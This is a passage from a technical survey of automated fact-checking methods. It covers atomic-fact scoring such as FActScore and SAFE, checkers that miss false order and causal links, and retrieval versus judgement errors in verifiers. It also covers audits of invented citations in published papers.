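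A checker would have to test whether a step follows from the steps before it to catch the false inference in the library paragraph. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attempts this. A language model translates each step and its premises into formal logic for Z3, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together. The system also checks facts by web search. On 13 long pieces of reasoning, it found 80% of the faulty sentences on average, compared with 66% for GPT-5 prompted to judge each sentence without these tools. But only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty, compared with 43% for GPT-5.

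Many of these false alarms follow from the design. The system rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption, and it marks a fact as wrong if the search finds nothing. The researchers accepted this because a person reviews the flags. A live checker with the same error rate would keep interrupting correct work. Even this system skipped 859 of the 2,030 sentences because they contained nothing it could verify.

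### Code compared with written analysis

Other systems have a language model write code for each step and judge the result. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the code contributes by training versions of one model to find the first error in a mathematical solution by running code, writing an analysis, or both. On a scale that rewards both finding errors and accepting correct solutions, code alone scored 69.6, written analysis alone 78.8, and the two together 80.5.

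Code alone was 5.8 points behind analysis on school arithmetic and 13.2 points behind on olympiad problems, where a proof may depend on steps that a short program cannot test.

In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) found a similar pattern when they used code to discard solutions with calculation errors before a small language model scored the rest. With the filter, accuracy rose in algebra, number theory and counting but fell in geometry and on the hardest problems. Because the filter can only remove solutions, it probably removed some correct ones where accuracy fell.

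*Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (2025) reports that, on questions about tables, code made judgements of single steps more accurate, but the trained checkers were unreliable on data unlike their training data.

Written analysis can cover a misread problem or a poor strategy, which the live algebra checker cannot. But its verdict depends on a language model's judgement, and that model may make the same mistake as the generator.

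## Checking facts one at a time when the story is false

Most writing about people and events has no equations or code to test, so a checker usually extracts short factual statements, as FacTool does when it checks answers to questions, and reports the share that the evidence supports. But a biography or news report also arranges and connects its facts, and those connections can be false even when every fact is true.

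### Scoring a text by its facts

Most of these checkers follow a method from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). A language model breaks an answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each give one piece of information, and the checker compares each of them with a trusted source. The score of an answer is then

score = (facts that the source supports) / (all facts in the answer)

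A model's FActScore is the share of its facts that the source supports, averaged over the questions it answers. The formula gives every fact the same weight. It also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

Biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, so Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which searches the web, at 71.5%. Depending on the system, the average biography contained 26 to 41 facts in 111 to 155 words. An automated version of the checker estimated the human scores with an error rate below 2%.

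Wei and colleagues followed in 2024 with SAFE, which can cover many more topics because it looks facts up with Google Search. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), SAFE sends five queries for each fact and reads only the search result snippets, so it sometimes rejects a true fact that the full page would support.

FActScore and SAFE used models that are long out of date, but newer checkers still split text into facts and check each one. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore with the same assumptions. Other methods from 2025 and 2026 do this too, but they keep more context with each fact, choose how finely to split the text, or test how the facts fit together.

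### A false account made of true statements

Suppose that the council in Marlow Bay cut the library's budget. The library closed on Sundays to save money, and visits then fell by a fifth. The reading club moved from Sundays to Saturdays, which allowed it to keep all its members. An invented account tells the story differently:

> Visits to the Marlow Bay library fell by a fifth. The council then cut its budget, and the library closed on Sundays because of the fall in visits. The reading club kept all its members even though it had moved to Saturdays.

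A checker that splits this account into single facts would extract five statements: visits fell by a fifth, the council cut the budget, the library closed on Sundays, the club kept all its members, and the club moved to Saturdays. All five are true, so the account scores 100%.

| Lost in splitting | What the account implies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Visits fell before the council cut the budget | The cut came first |
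| Cause | The fall in visits led to the Sunday closing | The Sunday closing led to the fall in visits |
| Contrast | The move to Saturdays made it harder to keep members | The move allowed the club to keep them |
| Emphasis | The story is mainly about a library losing its visitors | The story is mainly about a budget cut |

A reader would wrongly conclude that the town lost interest in its library and the council responded. None of the extracted statements contains that error, so it is outside the checker's scope.

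### True events in the wrong order

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) measured how often checkers miss errors in the order of events. They built their test set, MontageLie, from 1,303 long texts, either transcripts of television series or works of literature, each with a correct summary. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each summary into a chronological list of events. A program shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new summary from it, adding one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after everything already written.

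In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. In the false version, she goes out with John first, which seems to provoke Mike's violence.

Each text has four false summaries, which differ in the share of event pairs they put in the wrong order. For a text with ten events, which form 45 pairs, the easiest version to detect would reverse 36 to 40 pairs and the hardest only 3 to 6. Annotators reviewed the false summaries of 50 texts. At every level of difficulty, at least 96% of the summaries had a changed meaning and at least 98% kept the events themselves intact.

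Zheng and colleagues report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a checker scores a randomly chosen true summary higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A perfect checker reaches 100%, and one that guesses reaches 50%.

FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini, had an average AUC of 50.45%. It gave high scores to nearly all the summaries, true or false. The same model reached 64.23% when it read the whole source and summary and rated how well they agreed. That is still poor, but splitting the text removed almost all of the model's ability to distinguish true summaries from false ones.

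GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, so current models would probably do better at reading the whole text. FActScore would gain much less from a stronger model, because the statements it judges no longer contain the order of events.

### Adding a test of order

DoveScore, the repair that Zheng and colleagues propose, separates events from descriptions such as "octopuses have three hearts", which have no place in a sequence. It checks every fact against the source. It then puts the events that pass into two lists, one in the order of the source and one in the order of the summary, and compares the lists. The score is

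DoveScore = *α* × *S*<sub>E</sub> × *S*<sub>EO</sub> + (1 − *α*) × *S*<sub>D</sub>

- *α* is the share of the facts that are events;
- *S*<sub>E</sub> is the share of the events that the source supports;
- *S*<sub>EO</sub> is the share of event pairs that are in the right order;
- *S*<sub>D</sub> is the share of the descriptions that the source supports.

The first two sentences of the library account contain three events and no descriptions, so *α* = 1. All three events happened, so *S*<sub>E</sub> = 1. The cut came first, then the closing, then the fall in visits, but the account puts the fall in visits before the other two. Two of the three pairs are therefore in the wrong order, so *S*<sub>EO</sub> = 1/3. The two sentences score 33%, instead of the 100% they would score if order were ignored.

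| Method | AUC, easiest version | AUC, hardest version | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85% | 49.65% | 50.45% |
| AlignScore, which checks whole sentences | 56.51% | 56.30% | 56.63% |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text | 68.77% | 58.57% | 64.23% |
| DoveScore | 69.06% | 57.87% | 65.25% |

DoveScore beat FActScore by 14.8 points with the same language model. It beat having that model rate the whole text at once by only 1.0 point, and did slightly worse than the whole-text rating on the hardest version. Most of DoveScore's gain over FActScore therefore comes from restoring information that was lost when the text was split into separate facts. Unlike a single overall rating, however, the two lists can show which events are out of place.

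The only relation between events that the method tests is their order. The false "even though" in the library account wouldn't lower the account's score. A false causal claim wouldn't lower it either if the events were in the right order, as in the earlier claim that the library's new reading room caused a rise in lending.

### True facts with a false "because"

*LOREFACT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checkers notice several kinds of false connections. One example is "Because Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, it rotates slower than Earth." Both claims are true, but a planet's mass doesn't directly determine how fast it rotates.

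For the test, GPT-4o wrote 1,080 long answers on 36 topics, with instructions to include faulty connections between facts. Annotators identified 5,706 connections and sorted them into causes, conditions, sequences in time and contrasts. They judged 4,429 (78%) false.

SAFE gave these answers an average score of 93.0%, and VeriScore, a similar checker from 2024, gave them 93.3%. But SAFE detected only 3.2% of the connections, and VeriScore 1.0%. Both did better on real text. On 50 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, SAFE detected the connection in 40% of cases and VeriScore in 22%.

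Xie and colleagues built a checker that tests the facts as before but also examines each sentence as a whole. GPT-4o determines whether and how the sentence connects facts. The checker then searches for evidence about the connection, and five language models vote on whether the connection holds. The facts and the connection each contribute half of the sentence's score, so the Mars sentence gets 50%.

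This checker found 80.5% of the connections and gave the answers an average score of 59.2%. A lower score is appropriate for answers with so many false connections, but a checker could also give one by rejecting connections indiscriminately. Among the connections whose type it identified correctly, its verdict was right 73.7% of the time. If 78% of those connections were false, as in the whole dataset, a checker that rejected all of them would have been right more often.

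The checker tended to miss connections that the text only implies. It also accepted the overstatement that seasonal temperature differences would "completely disappear" if the Earth's axis had no tilt. Because it checks one sentence at a time, it could catch the false "because" in the library account but might miss the false order, which spans two sentences.

### Facts left out

An account can also mislead by omission. "Visits to the library fell by a fifth, and it closed on Sundays" contains two true facts and scores 100%, but it leaves out the budget cut. Min and colleagues acknowledged that a model could raise its FActScore by writing less or declining to answer. In their test, ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests.

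SAFE partly addresses this by also measuring recall, for which the user chooses a number *K* of supported facts that a good answer should contain. If an answer has *S* supported and *N* unsupported facts, then

- precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*);
- recall = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*;
- F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An answer with 60 supported facts and 15 unsupported ones has a precision of 80%. Its recall depends on *K*, a number that the user picks. If *K* is 100, the answer's recall is 60% and its F1@100 is 68.6%. Lowering *K* to 60 raises the same answer's recall to 100% and its F1 score to 88.9%, an increase of about 20 points.

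The recall term also ignores which facts an answer contains. A writer could replace the budget cut with the colour of the library's front door, and recall would stay the same. The term lowers the score of short answers, although being short isn't always a fault. A perfect answer with ten facts would have an F1@100 of only 18.2%. *FactAlign* (2024), a method for training models to write more factual text, uses *K* = 100 but also follows SAFE in adding to each question a request for as many details and examples as possible.

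VeriFact, a method from 2025, instead compares the answer with a list of reference facts drawn up by people and language models. It can detect a missing fact as long as that fact is on the list. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) leaves recall out of its score because the choices of *K* and of reference facts are both subjective. A checker can detect the missing budget cut only if someone has decided beforehand that an account of the library should mention it.

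### What splitting is good for

Checking each sentence or text as a whole also has drawbacks. In the FActScore test, 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A reader can't tell from a single verdict which part of such a sentence is wrong. A search for one specific fact is also more likely than a search for a long passage to find a page that contradicts it.

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) compared ways of splitting sentences into statements, using six sets of texts. They also trained a small model to do the splitting. The model first lists relations such as cause, time and comparison, then writes statements that preserve them. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class of text, supported and unsupported, and weights the two classes equally.

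| Way of splitting | Average number of pieces | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp, which often doesn't split at all | 1.7 | 65.9% |
| The trained splitter | 8.1 | 71.8% |
| VeriScore's instructions | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| FActScore's instructions | 22.9 | 65.5% |

The finest and coarsest splits had the lowest scores. FActScore's instructions produced overlapping statements and trivial ones, such as that 12 February 2025 is a date. Each extra statement also requires another search and adds another chance of a false alarm.

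With too little splitting, the checker accepted almost everything. On long answers from Microsoft's Copilot that were split by DyDecomp, it accepted 93.7% of the supported answers but detected only 8.0% of the unsupported ones. With the trained splitter, it detected 50.0% of the unsupported answers but accepted only 61.1% of the supported ones. The average of the two rates rose from 50.9% to 55.5%, still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

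### Keeping the context

Several recent methods try to keep the benefits of splitting text into separate facts without losing context. TriQua attaches details such as time, place and cause to the fact they qualify. From a sentence about France's population, it extracts the figure 64.5 million with two labels, one for the year 2026 and one for the exclusion of overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, the checker marks that label as an error and still credits the rest.

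On biographies from the FActScore study, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore using the same language model. But the human scores count only single facts, so this result doesn't show whether TriQua detects false connections. On a set of short claims, Liu and colleagues got an F1 of 86.2% without splitting the claims and 85.9% with TriQua. With a smaller model, the scores were 87.6% and 83.5%. The evidence was supplied in this test, so splitting couldn't help find it, and a single rejected detail was enough to reject a claim.

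The best amount of text to check at once may depend on the sentence. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) maps which people, things and dates a sentence links to one another. If the links form one compact group, the checker checks the whole sentence at once. If they form a long chain or separate groups, it checks each link individually, using the full sentence as context. It searches again only for links that remain unresolved.

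With GPT-5.1, ElementCheck scored 56.6% and VeriScore 35.6% on a measure that multiplies the share of sentences a checker covers by its accuracy on those sentences. Much of ElementCheck's advantage came from coverage. On 2,468 sentences that both checkers covered with GPT-4o-mini, they were about equally good at separating supported sentences from the rest, but ElementCheck was better at distinguishing refuted sentences from unresolved ones. ElementCheck also used about 21 searches per answer, compared with 94 for SAFE. But Wang and colleagues say that it only partly covers causes and evidence that extend over several paragraphs.

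Other results suggest that the method of splitting matters more for complicated text. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports higher accuracy than FActScore-style splitting on all five of its datasets, by 1.3 to 21.9 points. *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a checker that keeps the relations between facts in a graph. The checker gained only 0.63 points on claims that combine two pieces of evidence, but more on claims that combine three or four.

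These gains come mostly from checking facts better, not from detecting rearranged stories. Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2026) test a connection more directly by checking whether the claim and the evidence link the same events by the same relation. This test could reject the false reason for the Sunday closing if a council document gave the real one.

### Sound but misleading

A checker could test every stated fact and connection and still pass a misleading text, because readers infer more than the words state. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that a man had a fight with his partner and decided to leave her. Most readers will assume that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If he had decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading, although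 both parts are true.

The criticism is aimed mainly at checkers that translate claims into formal logic and accept whatever follows from verified facts. Suppose a checker has verified that tariffs for France will go up by 10%. It follows logically that tariffs will go up for France or for some other European countries, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true. But a reader would take the second statement to mean that other countries might face higher tariffs, which the evidence doesn't support.

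Chan and colleagues argue that requiring a claim to pass both the logical test and some further test would cause false alarms, because people reasonably accept many inferences that don't follow by strict logic. They propose that a language model list what readers are likely to infer from a claim, so that the checker can test those inferences too. For the library account, the list might include "the council cut the budget because fewer people were visiting", which would bring the error within the checker's scope. They don't test the proposal in an experiment, and the model might overlook an important inference or invent one that no reader would make.

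Kekatos and colleagues accept the objection as a limit on formal methods but consider it less serious for claims about arithmetic. In their survey, they also found no criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. They add that even a method that met such a criterion might not preserve what the original text implied.

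## When the evidence is found and the verdict is still wrong

A checker that splits text into single facts never tests the connections between them, so it misses false ones. A checker can also test the right claim, find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. Developers can prevent this second kind of error if they know which step went wrong.

An overall accuracy score doesn't show whether errors come from poor search or poor judgement, because in the formula *s* × *e* × *r* × *j* either a low *r* (search) or a low *j* (judgement) can lower the product. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated the two by saving the passages the judge read for each of 293 claims. The claims were already single statements, so the checker had nothing to extract.

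The claims came from three public datasets: 100 from FEVER, which is based on Wikipedia; 93 from FEVER 2.0, which adds claims designed to be difficult; and 100 from AVeriTeC, which contains real claims that fact-checking organisations had examined. Each claim has a reference label of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and AVeriTeC also uses "conflicting evidence". The main experiments used one small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, which is far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

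### From the document store to the verdict

The checker has four stages:

- **Retrieval** searches a store of documents and returns up to 40 candidate passages.
- **Search control** decides what to search for and whether to search again. The simplest version searches once, with the claim as the query.
- **Judgement** is a model call that reads the claim and up to eight passages. The judge gives a verdict and its reasons, and marks whether each passage supports or refutes the claim.
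- **Validation rules**, which a program applies, test whether the rest of the judge's reply justifies the verdict. If not, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information".

One rule requires the judge to have marked at least one passage as agreeing with its verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Another requires the evidence for a "supported" verdict to cover the whole claim. A third requires the verdict "conflicting evidence" when some passages support the claim and others contradict it, and allows it only then. For claims with words such as "said" or "announced", the last rule uses a second model call to check whether the passages establish who said what and when.

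One FEVER claim states that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge marked the sentence as refuting the claim and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no supporting passage, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information".

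The rule detected a real contradiction but could only withdraw the verdict. If the program had instead taken the verdict from the judge's marks, the answer would have been right.

A verdict of "not enough information" leaves a claim unresolved, so its effect depends on how unresolved claims are handled. If a reader sees only the rejected claims, the false statement about Labor Day goes unflagged. If the system treats every unresolved claim as an error, true claims with this verdict become false alarms.

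### Complete evidence, wrong verdict

Pavlíček and colleagues first made the evidence very easy to find. The stores for FEVER and FEVER 2.0 held only 46 and 52 passages, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own store of one to ten questions and answers written by the dataset's annotators. Annotators had identified evidence for 228 of the 293 claims, and a single search gave the judge all of that evidence for 226 of the 228.

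The checker still got 62 of the 228 wrong. Better search could have corrected at most two of these errors. Four more came from replies that the program could not use, and in the other 56 the checker had complete evidence but gave the wrong verdict.

Many of the wrong verdicts were "not enough information". The checker returned this verdict for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself gave this verdict for 15 of those 33, and the rules overturned its verdict for the other 18.

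| Reason for "not enough information" | Source | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| The test of who said what withheld the verdict | Rules | 8 |
| The verdict contradicted the judge's own reasoning | Rules | 5 |
| The verdict was right, but no passage had a matching mark | Rules | 3 |
| The judge reported a conflict without clear evidence on both sides | Rules | 2 |
| The judge didn't draw an inference that the annotators accepted | Judge | 5 |
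| The judge didn't treat a satirical or invented source as refuting the claim | Judge | 4 |
| The judge didn't do a calculation or weigh up the evidence | Judge | 4 |
| The judge found an unusual phrase unclear | Judge | 2 |

The split between judge and rules comes directly from the saved replies. The finer categories are less certain, because Anthropic's model Claude proposed them and nobody validated them independently.

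Some of the judge's abstentions are defensible. It abstained on the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, given a passage that describes it as science fiction. The annotators took the passage to refute the claim, but a film can be both. In other cases, the judge failed to do the necessary work, such as dividing one number in the evidence by another to check a percentage.

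The rules changed 24 verdicts in all. They removed 10 correct verdicts and turned 5 wrong ones into correct abstentions. The other 9 were wrong before and after. On AVeriTeC, the rules lowered correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100, one fewer than a checker would get by answering "refuted" every time.

Most of the damage came from the test of who said what, which withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct. The test is set off by words on a list, such as the verb "states", so it mistook the claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states" for a report of what someone said.

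That fault is easy to repair. Pavlíček and colleagues recommend recording the verdict before and after validation. Without that record, the lost verdicts look like excessive caution by the judge. They don't recommend dropping the rules, since a verdict without a supporting passage is of little use to a reader.

### Over-strict judges

A larger model doesn't necessarily abstain less. Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same passages to ten open-weight judges with 9 to 122 billion parameters. On 215 claims with a definite reference label, the checker returned "not enough information" for 17 to 82 claims, depending on the judge. The 9-billion-parameter model abstained least, on 17. The researchers didn't trace whether the passages contained the complete evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been right.

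In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues gave language models the annotated evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with unrelated passages. A 9-billion-parameter model judged 186 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family judged only 156 correctly. The larger model abstained far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. Asking the smaller model five times and taking the majority verdict raised its score to 196. When the researchers withheld the annotated evidence and left only the unrelated passages, the checkers they tested still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims.

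Over-strictness was also the most common fault in Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, a system that checks what peer reviewers say about a scientific paper against the paper itself. One of its tests uses 500 claims taken from the papers, so every claim is true and the right verdict is always "supported". The researchers read 150 errors on this test, 30 from each of five models released in 2024 and 2025:

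- in 83 (55.3%), the judge had the right passage but demanded more detail than the label required;
- in 54 (36.0%), the search missed the passage;
- in 13 (8.7%), the program could not read a verdict from the reply.

In one case GPT-5-mini would not confirm a claim that quoted a score of 44.91%, because it would not vouch for the exact figure.

The researchers also gave each judge the paragraph from which the claim came, which removed the need to search. The accuracy of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, rose from 90.4% to 98.8%, so most of its errors had come from the search. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 84.4% to 86.0%. When o4-mini was given the whole paper, it scored 86.6%, lower than with the ten passages that the search had selected.

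The test Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues used contains no false claims, so it can reveal only false alarms. A checker that accepted everything would score 100%. Qwen2.5-7B, an older and weaker model, beat GPT-5-mini in most of the search setups because it answered "supported" slightly more often. On real reviewers' claims, which may be false, GPT-5-mini scored 37.9% and Qwen2.5-7B 17.0% when both read the whole paper. Making the judge accept claims more readily would therefore improve the score on true claims, but it might also let more false ones pass, which this test cannot measure.

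### What the store leaves out

In their second experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small stores with full collections. FEVER and FEVER 2.0 used a complete copy of Wikipedia, with 20.8 million passages, and AVeriTeC used 72,768 archived web documents. The accuracy of the single search fell by 17 to 29 percentage points.

They also tried three more elaborate search methods. In the first, the model judges whether it has enough evidence and may search again. In the second, it writes a list of questions before searching. In the third, an agent chooses its own searches and decides which passages to read.

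| Method | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, small stores | About 1 | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| One search, full collections | About 1 | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| One search, full collections, second run | About 1 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| Search again if needed, full collections | 2.3–2.7 | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| Questions first, full collections | 4.6 | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% |
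| Agent, full collections | 7.7–10.9 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |

None of the three recovered the loss. Most of their gains and losses were no larger than the difference between two runs of the single search, in which the judge received identical input for 292 of the 293 claims. In a later run under steadier conditions, searching again gained one to four points. The agent beat the single search on FEVER and AVeriTeC by 4 to 7 points in both runs, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent was slightly ahead on FEVER and behind on FEVER 2.0. Overall, it scored 54.2% to the single search's 55.7% and made almost nine model calls per claim.

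Accuracy fell for different reasons on the two kinds of collection. On Wikipedia, the judge still gave correct verdicts on 101 of the 128 claims with evidence, but its correct verdicts on the 65 claims labelled "not enough information" fell from 49 to 14. For 39 of these 65 claims, the small stores had contained nothing on the subject, so abstaining was easy. The full Wikipedia has pages on the subject, and the judge usually based a definite verdict on them. Nobody checked whether those verdicts were wrong, and some of the labels may be incorrect.

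AVeriTeC's annotators had cited web pages for 99 of the claims, but the collection contained every cited page for only 39 of those. With the single search, the judge received all the cited pages for only six.

| Errors on claims with evidence, all three datasets | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence in the store but not found | 0 | 28 |
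| Evidence found but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Unusable or unfinished reply | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The document store therefore limits a checker's scope, just as the choice of claims does. Suppose the only record of the Marlow Bay library's opening is a ledger in the town hall. A checker that searches the web can extract the claim that the library opened in 1962 and write a perfect query, but *r* is still 0. A better judge can't help, because the only correct response to the available evidence is to abstain. The checker could settle the date only if the ledger were added to the store.

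A claim can sometimes be settled even when a cited page is missing, because another page may contain the same information. The single search gave the right verdict for 23 of the 60 AVeriTeC claims with a cited page missing. It did no better on the 39 claims whose pages were all in the collection, getting 13 right. Switching to this collection also replaced the annotators' short answers with ordinary web text, which is harder to search and to judge. The missing pages therefore can't explain all 37 errors on the 60 claims.

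Other studies find that search matters more when the evidence is harder to find. Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *FACTS & EVIDENCE*, examined 30 errors by a checker that searches the open web. They traced 53.3% to the search, 26.7% to badly worded claims and 20.0% to the judge. The sample is small, and they evaluated the checker with GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found that replacing search results with annotated evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. On social media claims about the climate, Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, was less accurate with search results than with the claim alone.

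### Evidence that includes the answer

If search is the weak point, carefully chosen evidence should help. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 to rate more than 6,000 political claims that journalists at the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. The six possible ratings run from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact's term for a ridiculous falsehood.

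Some models could search the web. In a separate condition, the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles from their own database. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over the six ratings, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Memory only | Web search | PolitiFact summaries, no web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

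Without outside evidence, models with built-in reasoning gained only 0.06 on average. Web search helped the two OpenAI models considerably, and GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim in 46% of its answers. Gemini almost never cited a page.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by copying it. The experiment shows that models can use a finished fact-check, but it doesn't show how well they would judge the same evidence without the verdict.

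The models made errors even when they were given the verdict. When GPT-4o received six summaries for each claim, the right one was among them about 98% of the time, but the model rated only 86% of the claims correctly. For at least 12% of the claims, it received the right summary but gave another rating or abstained. In the few cases where the right summary was missing, the models often gave a rating when they should have abstained.

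PolitiFact had already covered every claim in the test, and most of the claims were older than the models. A database of finished fact-checks helps much less with a new claim, because it contains no verdict on the claim until somebody has investigated it.

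## Reference checkers that confirm a source exists

A reference names the document a checker needs to find, so the search is easier than for most factual claims. Language models sometimes invent references, and looking up a title takes little work, so several large AI conferences now automatically look up the references in submitted papers. But a cited paper may exist and still contain nothing that supports the sentence citing it.

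### Four questions about a reference

The library paragraph cites Okafor (2021), *Reading Habits in Small Towns*, for a survey of libraries of similar size. A checker can run four checks on this reference, each requiring a wider scope than the last.

| Question | What the checker has to read | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The title and a catalogue | Nobody wrote such a study |
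| Are its details right? | The whole reference and the catalogue record | The study is by someone other than Okafor |
| Is it on the topic? | The citing sentence and the title or abstract | The citing sentence is about heating costs |
| Does it support the sentence? | The citing sentence and the relevant passage | Okafor surveyed schools, not libraries |

A program can answer the first two questions by looking up each reference in a database, as FacTool does with Google Scholar. The program splits each entry in the reference list into title, authors, year and other fields, then searches for the title in catalogues such as OpenAlex or Crossref, a registry of the identifiers (DOIs) that publishers give to articles.

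Titles often contain small slips, so the program accepts a near match. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) measured the similarity of two titles as

similarity = 1 − *d* / *L*

where *d* is the number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other, and *L* is the length of the longer title. They treated a reference as suspect if no title in their databases reached 0.9.

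If a writer cites Okafor's study as *Reading Habits of Small Towns*, two of the 29 characters are wrong. The similarity is 0.93, so the program finds the study. But if the full title ends with ": A Survey of Forty Libraries" and the writer leaves that out, half of the 58 characters are missing. The similarity is 0.5, so the program flags a real study.

The program answers the second question by comparing the authors, year and other details with the catalogue record. In *CITEANCHOR*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) examined 423 faulty references from real papers. In 185 of them (44%), only the authors were wrong, so a checker that looked up the title alone would have passed them. *Testing Our Foundations*, a 2026 audit of computing education papers, gives an example of a reference whose title and venue are real but whose listed authors are all wrong.

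A lookup cannot answer the fourth question because it doesn't check the sentence that cites the study. If that sentence is wrong because Okafor surveyed schools, the lookup will miss the error, however large the database is.

A cited paper can also be on the topic without supporting the claim. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) uses the label "peripheral" for a paper on a related topic that doesn't discuss the claim. Other labels cover papers that contradict the claim and papers that support only part of it. For example, if Okafor surveyed forty libraries in one county, the study would only partly support a sentence about small-town libraries in general.

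### Invented references in published papers

*Fabricated citations* by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), published in *The Lancet*, is the largest audit of biomedical papers so far. It covers 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. A program compared each reference with the record for its identifier in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. A reference counted as invented if it didn't match that record and its title did not appear in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar.

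The audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. The rate rose to one paper in 458 during 2025, and for early 2026 (the first seven weeks) it was one in 277. Most of the affected papers had one or two, but CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a surgical paper in which 18 of 30 references were invented. The invented references fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works.

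Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the program's precision at 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may not be invented. The true total is still probably higher. Topaz and colleagues didn't measure how many invented references the program missed, and they left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the program could detect an invented reference only if it carried an identifier that didn't belong to it.

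Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, summarise another audit, by Zhao and colleagues (a different group from the developers of GenPRM). Zhao and colleagues compared the share of titles missing from databases with the share before language models came into wide use, and used the increase to estimate that there were about 147,000 invented references in 2025 across four large collections of papers. Neither audit proves that a language model wrote any particular reference, and some may have come from paper mills, which are companies that sell fake papers.

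Computing has the same problem. Sakai and colleagues found invented references in 20 papers accepted at three major language technology conferences in 2024, and in 275 accepted in 2025. Russinovich and two co-authors conclude in *Phantom References* (2026) that peer review alone doesn't reliably catch such references. An automated audit of one venue cost only about $0.04 per paper.

### How conferences and arXiv responded

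*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) describes a program that the machine learning conference used to check references against several databases and a web search. The program had a "significant false positive rate", so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The organisers desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, turning it down without judging its scientific merit, but allowed appeals. Li, Lin and Ma (2026) count 647 such submissions in *Source or It Didn't Happen*.

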